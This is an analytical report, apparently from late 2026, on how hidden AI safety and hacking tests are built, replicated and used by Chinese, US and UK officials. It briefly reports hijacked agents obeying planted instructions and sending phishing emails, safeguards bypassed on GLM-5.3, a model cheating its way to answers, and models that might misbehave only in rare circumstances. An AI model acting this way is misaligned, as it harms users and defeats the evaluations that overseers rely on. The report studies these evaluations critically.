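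The 9.5% limit also assumes that the 30 requests are a random sample from a known population, such as all the malicious hacking requests that users send to chatbots in a year. CAISI wrote its requests to cover certain topics and to have a clearly malicious purpose, so they are not a random sample of what users send. The test left out requests that hide their malicious purpose, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

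The requests may also be too similar to count as 30 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the test consists of six ideas, each in five wordings, and a model always responds the same way to all five wordings of an idea. The test then has only six independent questions, and the limit after a perfect score rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. Outsiders cannot check a hidden set for repetition or judge whether its requests were unusually easy, as a reader with access to them could.

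A larger test doesn't solve this problem by itself. If CAICT draws thousands of questions at random from its bank, the score will be a precise estimate of how the model would do on the whole bank, but it will be a precise estimate of how often the model causes harm in use only if the bank resembles what users ask.

### Two meanings of "safe"

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named for. A "safety" test can have a correct answer key, fair grading and a large sample, and still measure something narrower, such as how readily a model refuses requests.

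Yang and colleagues' data contain a clear example. The table shows each model's results across all the plain and disguised requests. The first column of figures counts any safe reply, including a refusal. The second, calculated by subtraction, excludes replies with typical refusal phrases. These measures resemble CAICT's Safety Score and Responsibility Score, respectively.

| Model | All safe replies | Safe replies that were not refusals |
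|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 89% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72% | 42% |

Qwen3.5 is the safest model by the first definition, but DeepSeek-V3.2 leads by a wide margin under the second. An official who wants to keep harmful text off a website would reasonably choose the first definition. The second suits a counselling service, which needs a chatbot to redirect a distressed user instead of ending the conversation. Like CAICT's Responsibility Score, the second definition gives no credit for a correct refusal, which is a weakness here because all the requests were designed to produce harmful content. Searching for set phrases is also a crude way to find refusals. Still, anyone who read only that a hidden test had ranked the four models by "safety" wouldn't know which order to expect.

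People can also disagree about whether an individual reply is safe. Yang and colleagues, for example, counted an accurate Chinese translation of a French sentence as unsafe because the sentence called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed its dangers. Many translators would object, and they can do so because the paper prints the example. The dataset's page, SparkShieldLab's *C-SafeQA*, also offers the prompts, replies and labels to approved applicants, but the full policy behind the labels is still secret.

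AI graders disagree in similar ways. Researchers working for Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, had six AI models assess a chatbot's replies on subjects such as finance (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*). Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the replies unsafe, on the ground that an AI model shouldn't give such advice at all. The graders agreed more on violence, where the meaning of "unsafe" is less open to dispute.

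### Could the institutes find these errors themselves?

Institutes can review their own tests, and publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will find its faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, released in 2021, are still invalid. It also notes that owners rarely revise a benchmark after release. SWE-bench Verified was public and widely used, yet it took 18 months for OpenAI to announce that it would stop using the benchmark.

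OpenAI had also helped create SWE-bench Verified, so it was finding faults in its own test. An institute could do the same in private. Wang and colleagues have released their auditing tool, and *Fantastic Bugs* describes a way to find suspicious questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. One warning sign might be a question that weak models pass and strong ones fail. When experts reviewed the flagged questions, they found that up to 84% were faulty. CAISI already estimates the difficulty of each task from such patterns, so it has much of the data it would need.

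Hidden tests need not be worse than public ones, but outsiders still have reason to doubt a particular hidden test, because internal reviewers can miss many errors. Three experts independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet at least 82 faulty tasks remained. CAISI reproduced developers' scores on public tests, but that could not reveal an unfair grading rule in PortBench.

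Publishing a test also lets outsiders check how a correction affects earlier results. When Alibaba's team corrected Humanity's Last Exam, readers could see which questions had changed and recalculate old scores. If an institute corrects a hidden test, its earlier results may be wrong, but the public won't know unless the institute announces the correction.

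## Retesting the same model with different questions

Outsiders who replicate a hidden test with their own questions are unlikely to repeat any mistakes in its answer key or any lenient grading, so if the two results agree, such errors probably didn't produce them. If the results disagree, one test may be faulty or just harder, and readers who can't see either test can't tell which is the case.

### Comparing gaps instead of scores

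Testers can partly get around differences in difficulty by running at least two models on each test. As a rough approximation, model i's score on test j is

s_ij = a_i − h_j + e_ij

Here a_i is how well model i does in general, h_j is how hard test j is, and e_ij is anything specific to model i on test j, including luck and grading mistakes. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same test removes h_j.

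Suppose an institute's hidden test gives two chatbots 90% and 70%, and a university's own test gives them 75% and 55%. The university's test is harder, but both tests put the chatbots 20 points apart, so the university has confirmed the comparison without seeing the institute's questions. (This doesn't work near 0% or 100%, where scores have no room to differ.)

If the university had found 75% for both chatbots, the tests would really conflict. The first chatbot's developer might have tuned it to the institute's style of question, or either grader might have misjudged one of the chatbots. Each group could run the other's grader on the replies it had collected, without revealing any questions. If the conflict then disappeared, the graders must have caused it. But this works only if the graders follow general rules, because a separate rubric for each question would reveal the questions.

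Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence when they share sources of error, such as the same grading model or list of jailbreaks. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, the average of the two results is as precise as the average of 2/(1 + ρ) independent tests. That is 2 tests if ρ is 0, 1.3 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.1 if ρ is 0.8.

### What open weights change

Outsiders don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer also can't change or withdraw a downloaded copy. A second group can therefore test exactly the same model a year later.

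Such tests can accumulate quickly. CAISI published an assessment of the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, and Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published its own twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but anyone who doubts it can download GLM-5.3 and try similar attacks.

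The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 too, in October, and found that it could carry out multistage attacks but also broke its instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This kind of cheating complicates replication, because a model that finds a shortcut in one test but not in another will get conflicting scores even if both sets of questions are sound.

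A company has much more control over tests of a closed model. It can replace the version under test, monitor users and ban them. These powers help stop criminals, but they also mean that an uninvited tester who sends hundreds of hacking requests can continue only if the company allows it.

A model can also be called "open-weight" before its weights are available. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised the weights by 4 November. Until then, outsiders could use the model through Moonshot's servers, but testing it that way would have meant sending Moonshot the questions. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, slightly overstates the problem by writing that nobody outside the company could check its figures before the weights were available.

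Even when two groups test the same open-weight model, they may not be testing quite the same thing. These models are too large for most computers, so testers often rent them from a hosting company, and those with private questions choose one that promises not to keep any data. *How far behind are open models?* warns that hard-to-detect bugs sometimes make a model perform slightly worse on such hosts than when its developer runs it. This would make open-weight models look weaker, especially on private tests.

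### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot released the weights. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One was ExploitBench, the public test of turning browser flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models achieved it in 20 on average. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes how the test gives credit for progress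 through 16 levels, which is why Kimi K3 could still score 32%. If the levels count equally, Kimi K3 reached an average of about five per task and the American models about twelve.

Chance can't explain the difference in complete attacks. A model with no successes in 41 independent tasks probably has a true success rate below 7%, by the calculation used earlier for 30 refusals, and the American average was 49%. But all 41 flaws were in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, so the result may not hold for other targets.

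The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network in which UK AISI measures how far a model gets through a 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests completed it in six and seven. The average step is better evidence than the number of completed attacks, because with so few attempts the difference between one and six falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). UK AISI and CAISI describe the network's size and the number of steps, but outsiders would need the network itself to repeat the test.

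The models rank in the same order on both tests, although only one is public. The institutes also gave Kimi K3 an overall hacking score, but it isn't further evidence because they calculated it from ExploitBench alone.

Now that the weights are available, anyone can run ExploitBench on Kimi K3 and check the 32.2%, but outsiders can't check the American models' 76.2% because the institutes didn't name those models or say how many there were. If there were two, they could have scored about 75% and 77%, or about 60% and 92%. The institutes also switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

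The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison models. Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the unnamed group, but only about 9 behind the score CAISI had published for GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier and 25 behind Mythos Preview's. The unnamed models were therefore probably newer than Mythos Preview, unless the institutes had changed the set-up considerably. GLM-5.2's score rose by only 3 points between the two reports, which suggests they hadn't. Without names, readers also can't use release dates to work out how many months behind Kimi K3 was. CAICT's anonymous grades have the same defect, though here the unnamed models are on the American side of the comparison.

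### How independent are two allied institutes?

A joint test by two institutes produces only one result. The second institute's staff may catch the first's mistakes, but if both accept the same faulty task, the report will contain the error with both institutes' endorsement. Both also rely on American companies for versions of closed models without safeguards, so they have reason to avoid offending those companies.

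It is harder to say which way their interests would bias the result. A weak score for a Chinese model reassures US officials that American companies are ahead, while a strong one helps justify export controls and bigger testing budgets.

The institutes' separate tests of GLM-5.2 are better evidence than their joint one. UK AISI ran 70 of its own hacking tasks on the model, with five attempts at each, and found it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI used two public hacking tests, and the closest American models in its report also imply a lag of about four months. The institutes reached similar answers with different questions, though the exact match is partly luck, since leading models come out only every month or two.

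Irregular, a firm outside government, provides a check on the governments' results. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, which hadn't solved any challenge in one of the firm's sets of multistage attacks. Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on a harder set. Irregular thus ranked the two Chinese models in the same order as the governments did, and also found that Kimi K3 struggled to complete the hardest attacks.

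### How many months behind?

In July, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, after matching each open-weight model to a closed one with similar results. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months, using an index that combines several hacking tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It had earlier reported an average lag of four months since January for general ability.

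Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis to find when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. UK AISI returned to the question in December with three new simulated networks that have stronger defences (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

| Estimate (2026) | Open-weight model | What the tests measure | Lag | Counted up to |
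|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months | Model's release |
| Epoch AI, May | Best models since January | General ability | 4 months | Average over the period |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 hacking tasks | 4 months | Model's release |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months | Model's release |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | October |
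| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | Release of the weights |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days | 3 December |
| UK AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | 4–5 months | Model's or weights' release |

Raschka's two figures describe the same model with the same score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched, came out, and Raschka wrote 29 days later. A lag counted to the present grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

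The same difference in counting explains most of the apparent rise in the lag from UK AISI's July figures to Epoch AI's October one. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag is 6 to 7 months if measured to October, but 4 to 5 months if measured to GLM-5.3's release in August, as UK AISI would do it, which fits UK AISI's estimate.

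Kimi K3.1 Pro does seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. It was about two months behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, but four or five months behind on UK AISI's networks. Part of this difference may be deliberate, because Maier says Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

Some open-weight models are American. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's index, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. All these estimates compare models available to the public or selected customers. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves.

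One of UK AISI's own results falls outside its range of 4 to 7 months. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was released. V4 Pro must therefore have trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on that test. UK AISI also reports that the gap has narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months, but the older figures come from internal tests that it hasn't published, so outsiders can't check the trend.

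The estimates from May are the hardest to reconcile. CAISI and Epoch AI both measured general ability, but CAISI estimated a lag of 8 months and Epoch AI estimated 4. Epoch AI averaged over several models while CAISI looked at one, but the choice of tests probably matters more, as it did within CAISI's own results. *How far behind are open models?* found longer lags on private tests, which is consistent with this explanation.

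The private tests could exaggerate how far open-weight models lag, so contamination of the public tests may not explain the whole difference between the two estimates. Poor hosting could make open-weight models look worse on private tests, and *How far behind are open models?* points out that some closed developers may have had an advantage on them. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and testers had sent ARC-AGI questions to the companies' servers. The true lag in general ability in May could plausibly have been anywhere between the two estimates.

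### When governments share their tests

The British and American institutes also belong to a wider network of government testers. It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its name is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. After a pilot in November 2024, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a larger exercise, which the network described in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

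Half of the exercise examined whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. The members translated questions from three existing tests, on subjects such as privacy and crime, to produce 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran them all on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Australia then repeated the Mandarin part and Japan the Japanese part, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Because the questions stayed the same, this was reproduction rather than replication. The network's summary doesn't include how much the reruns differed from Singapore's results, which is the figure an outsider would most want.

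An AI model graded the replies, and people in each country checked its verdicts in their own languages. They found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also disagreed about what the grading rules meant, even when they worked in the same language and had detailed guides. The network had no standard rubric to settle these disagreements.

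For the other half, the United Kingdom tested Mistral Large's hacking ability with the public Cybench set, in English and Korean, and an internal French test of 13,000 prompts. Testers ran each item ten times with a temperature of 1 and a limit of 100 messages, producing 800 samples for Cybench and 130,000 for the French test. Colleagues from Australia, the United States, Singapore and the European Commission helped analyse the results, and Japan used the Cybench data to compare performance in Japanese and English.

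No second country reran the hacking tests, so they are closer to a shared audit than to a replication. France's part is the most interesting for hidden tests in general, because it let another government run an internal test and let the partners study the results without putting the questions online.

In the November pilot, the members hadn't agreed in advance on how to prompt the models, which made the results harder to compare. In February they all used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and the work went faster. But a bug in shared software can affect everyone's results, so an institute that wants to catch another's mistakes should sometimes use its own software.

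### Recognising each other's results

Mutual recognition would go further: one country would accept another's result instead of testing the model again. On 31 March 2026, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, called for work on mutual recognition at the first meeting of a new AI safety group in TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety. He chairs the group, and CAICT's Wei Kai is one of his deputies, according to AI Safety in China. So far, the proposal is only to explore the idea. Four days later, TC260 published six priorities, which include agent safety and grading the security of AI applications but not international recognition.

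Testing laboratories in other fields check one another by measuring the same sample. An open-weight model would work well as the sample for AI safety institutes because they can all run the same copy. Each institute could test it with a small shared set of questions and then with its own hidden set. Suppose two institutes each send the model 400 comparable requests and it refuses about 90% of them. If their results differed only by chance, they would be within about 4 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. The institutes would have to find the cause of any larger difference before either accepted the other's grades.

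The institutes would also have to agree on what counts as a pass and name the models and versions they tested, which CAICT usually doesn't do and the Kimi K3 report did only for the Chinese models. American officials are unlikely to accept a Chinese grade that partly measures political content, so recognition would have to cover separate results for subjects such as hacking or biological weapons. Governments are least willing to show each other their questions on these subjects.

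Access is also uneven. American and British testers can download the leading Chinese models, but a Chinese institute needs the companies' permission to test the best American models without their safeguards. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, so both sides could at least start with an American model as well as a Chinese one.

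## How governments use results that outsiders cannot check

A mistake in a hidden test does more damage once a government acts on the result. In China, companies use test scores to show officials that a chatbot is fit for public use. American officials cite test results when they warn businesses against Chinese models, and a classified test is supposed to identify the American models that the government should examine before release. Mistakes harm different people in each case, and only some of those people can do anything about them.

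### Filing a chatbot in China

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public an AI service that can shape public opinion must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out what such a service should achieve. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it partly to support filing.

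CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, lists the standard's 31 types of risk. Eight are political or concern public order, such as inciting separatism or harming the national image, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 range from breaches of copyright and privacy to medical advice that contradicts basic science. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. This requirement is in the main text, while the testing methods below are in an appendix provided for reference.

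| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank stops a chatbot from passing by refusing every question. CAICT's Safety Score alone would not prevent this. The bank's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by blocking every mention of politics.

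The rules are therefore public, but the company writes the test questions and the criteria for recognising each risk. It should also update the question banks at least once a month. Outsiders know the pass mark but not how difficult the questions are. The standard also suggests that companies collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model and then retest it. Its instructions for the question banks don't include keeping those questions out of the test.

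A model can also average 90% while failing every question on some subjects. The general bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks but only 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. If it adds none of them to the 14 smaller categories, a model could fail every question in eight of those categories, including privacy and trade secrets, and still score 92%.

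Officials and outside testers can also use the standard. It explains how to inspect a company's records and sample from its question banks, but it has no separate set of questions for the regulator. If officials use their own questions, a company that passed with questions from its own bank can't be sure of passing again.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. They know how chatbots fail, but they also have an interest in a pass mark they can reach. In its introduction, CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

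The filing test is mainly about content. The 31 types don't explicitly include hacking or biological weapons, although "other content prohibited by laws" could cover instructions for either. ChinAI describes an interview in which the law professor Zhang Linghan said that China's rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

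If a company's test questions are too easy, its chatbot can pass and still give users harmful answers. The standard requires a way for users to complain, but their complaints go to the company. If officials wrongly fail a chatbot on the company's own questions, the company loses time and sales, but it can review the replies and dispute the marks. American developers may not be able to do that when the test is classified.

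CAICT's certificates aren't part of filing and mainly help companies win customers. A customer who trusts a mistaken certificate suffers the consequences and has little to check it against. Public research can be more useful to a buyer. For example, researchers at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek R1 reason without stopping. Anyone thinking of installing R1 can check this by typing in the phrase.

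### Official warnings about Chinese models

The Commerce Department made much broader claims about CAISI's first DeepSeek report than the tests could support. In the department's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the only foreign models CAISI had tested were three from one Chinese company, and foreign AI also includes models from other countries, such as those of France's Mistral.

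Some of the findings did support a narrower warning, relevant to a business planning to give a DeepSeek-based agent access to its email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

CAISI calculated that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 its own tests showed DeepSeek V4 Pro costing less than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That figure depends on which statements the graders counted as misleading, just as a Chinese score for "harming the national image" depends on the graders in Beijing.

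Congress has since used CAISI's work to make a different argument, in a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the report on 20 November 2026. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. CAISI's tests were only part of their evidence, which also included hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

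In the foreword, the committees' chairmen cite a finding by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that Zhipu's model was the best open-weight model yet at hacking. They add that an American developer had found the model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The details match CAISI's and Anthropic's September papers on GLM-5.3. The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

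That conclusion goes further than the evidence. NIST's finding ranks Zhipu's model among open-weight models and doesn't measure its distance from American ones. Matching a model from five months earlier implies a lag of about five months, which is a small change from six and within UK AISI's range of four to seven months.

In 2025, Lutnick treated the weakness of Chinese models as a reason to avoid them, and in 2026 the chairmen did the same with the models' strength. Both arguments can be right, because a model can be easy to hijack and also good at hacking. But if officials give the same advice whether the score is low or high, they probably aren't basing it on the score.

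The committees also warn that Chinese models may differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But a Chinese developer has no obvious way to answer the warning, because a good result on an ordinary evaluation wouldn't count. The report also has a classified annex, which outsiders can't examine.

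In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order came a year after CAISI's first DeepSeek report. That sequence alone doesn't show that CAISI's tests led to the ban, although their findings on hijacking would have been a sensible reason for one.

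If the warnings are exaggerated, Chinese developers lose customers and American businesses pay more for AI than they need to. If they are too mild, the businesses and their customers suffer the attacks. A developer can't appeal against a warning as it could against a formal order, but outsiders can test open-weight models themselves, which makes warnings about those models the easiest official claims to dispute.

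### The June 2026 order

Outsiders have much less information when the government reviews American models before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the process.

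A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Participation is voluntary. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

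The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model beyond the benchmark, and warns that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. In 2024, the AI Security Institute planned one to two weeks for automated tests, including quality checks and reporting, another one to two weeks for standard manual work, and several weeks for the most thorough assessments. A 30-day review would cover the first two stages but could be tight for all three.

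The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore learn how its model did, but has no right to be told. The threshold is not public, unlike China's 90% threshold.

### Two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government blocked two models by other means. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the version open to the public. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access, anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

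Reuters obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. This concern is about who might use the models, and it doesn't show whether a test result contributed to it. The classified benchmark wasn't due until 1 August, so officials may not have had it yet.

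On 30 June, Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, ending a block that had lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) attributes the change to a Commerce Department review of the security concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a real danger or the danger was smaller than officials thought.

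American customers lost access too, although the letter was about foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider how they would check the nationality of their users. A company that could do this reliably might keep serving Americans during a similar block.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases. In a statement quoted in EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Export law gives companies little of this. The Export Control Reform Act, which HEAL Security names as the basis for the letter, exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

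OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, faced a milder restriction. On 26 June the company launched it only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for this after a preview of the model's capabilities. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the review was voluntary "in name only". The centre is a liberal think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as involuntary preapproval.

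The government's request and OpenAI's compliance are on record. One can plausibly infer that OpenAI complied out of fear, since the request became public only two weeks after the action against Anthropic, but OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns.

Just Security argues that a compulsory licensing system would need a basis in statute, which the order doesn't invoke, and that courts would quickly block a system that lacked this basis. This is partly why the export controls matter so much. The administration couldn't turn the order into a licensing law, but it had shown it could use another law to take a model off the market.

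### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its rules for voluntary review by the end of July and decided not to publish them. On 4 August, officials went over the framework with invited companies, while others remained "in the dark", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. Secrecy could therefore reduce the number of models the government tests.

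The framework's secrecy could also favour large companies. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers may have less to fear than the secrecy suggests, because the framework expressly doesn't restrict open models after release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This also limits what the review can achieve, since even a perfect test of closed American models would do nothing about open models such as Kimi K3.

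In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British institute, which depends on American companies for early access to models. If the framework prevented such sharing, the United States would lose one of the few outside checks on its tests.

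The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it. The government handed over 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the disclosure as only "very partly" successful. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides also reached an agreement about the key documents that month, but that the administration then declined to produce them.

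In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter in detail. The framework takes up seven pages, and a draft executive order that discusses legal authority takes up another seven. The remaining 46 pages are almost all emails telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model.

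In the index of withheld records, the earliest of these emails is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than a month before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving partners for early access before the written rules were complete. The index doesn't show whether that email concerned GPT-5.6, or how officials had decided that a model was covered.

### What the tests are known to have decided

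The public record links test results to some government decisions much more firmly than to others.

| Decision | On record | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch in China | The standard has a 90% pass mark and supports filing | How often a low score stops a launch |
| Commerce Department's DeepSeek warning | Lutnick cited CAISI's results | Whether other foreign models carry the same risks |
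| Federal ban on DeepSeek | Homeland Security issued the order | Whether CAISI's results influenced it |
| Block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lutnick cited possible misuse by foreign military intelligence | Whether a test result prompted the block |
| End of that block | Commerce reviewed the security concerns | Whether the models passed a new test |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI previewed its capabilities to officials, who asked for the limit | Which results, if any, worried them |
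| Choice of "covered" models | The order requires a classified benchmark | The threshold, the scores and the error rate |

The events of June don't show that a secret test decides which models reach the American market. Critics sometimes describe the system that way, and they may be right about it now. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, who called the approvals "opaque" and "almost vibes-based". If Khan is right, the problem in June was a lack of testing, and publishing the benchmark would not have fixed it.

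Even a well-run test might not justify a simple yes or no on whether a model is safe. The British institute said in 2024 that evaluations can't yet certify safety, and it left that judgement unchanged when it later added a note about its new name to the same page. Its recent reports on Chinese models compare their hacking abilities with those of other models and don't declare any of them safe. These facts suggest that the institute's view is much the same, although neither is a fresh statement of it.

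The institute's caution applies less strongly to a decision to hold a model back. One successful attack can show that a model is dangerous, but a model that withstands a hundred attacks may still be unsafe. Officials could therefore reasonably delay a release on evidence too weak to certify the model as safe.

### The case for confidentiality

In its letter to Protect Democracy, the government gives several reasons for secrecy. It says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some of the material. It also says that the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists, and it claims protection for advice to the president and communications with lawyers.

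Some of this is persuasive. A developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Companies also have to reveal unreleased products, and would be less willing to volunteer if rivals might read about them. The British institute takes similar precautions, using code names for companies and pre-release tests and giving staff access only to what they need. It says that detailed work on how AI could cause harm often requires sensitive information about the people who might cause it.

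The reasons don't apply equally to all 60 pages. Customer lists are clearly commercial information, and a description of the benchmark's hardest tasks could help an attacker. The danger of explaining how a company applies, how long the review takes or who makes the decision is less clear, and the order already makes part of this public. Officials had also discussed the framework with companies in August, although sharing a document in confidence is much less risky than publishing it.

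### The case for due process

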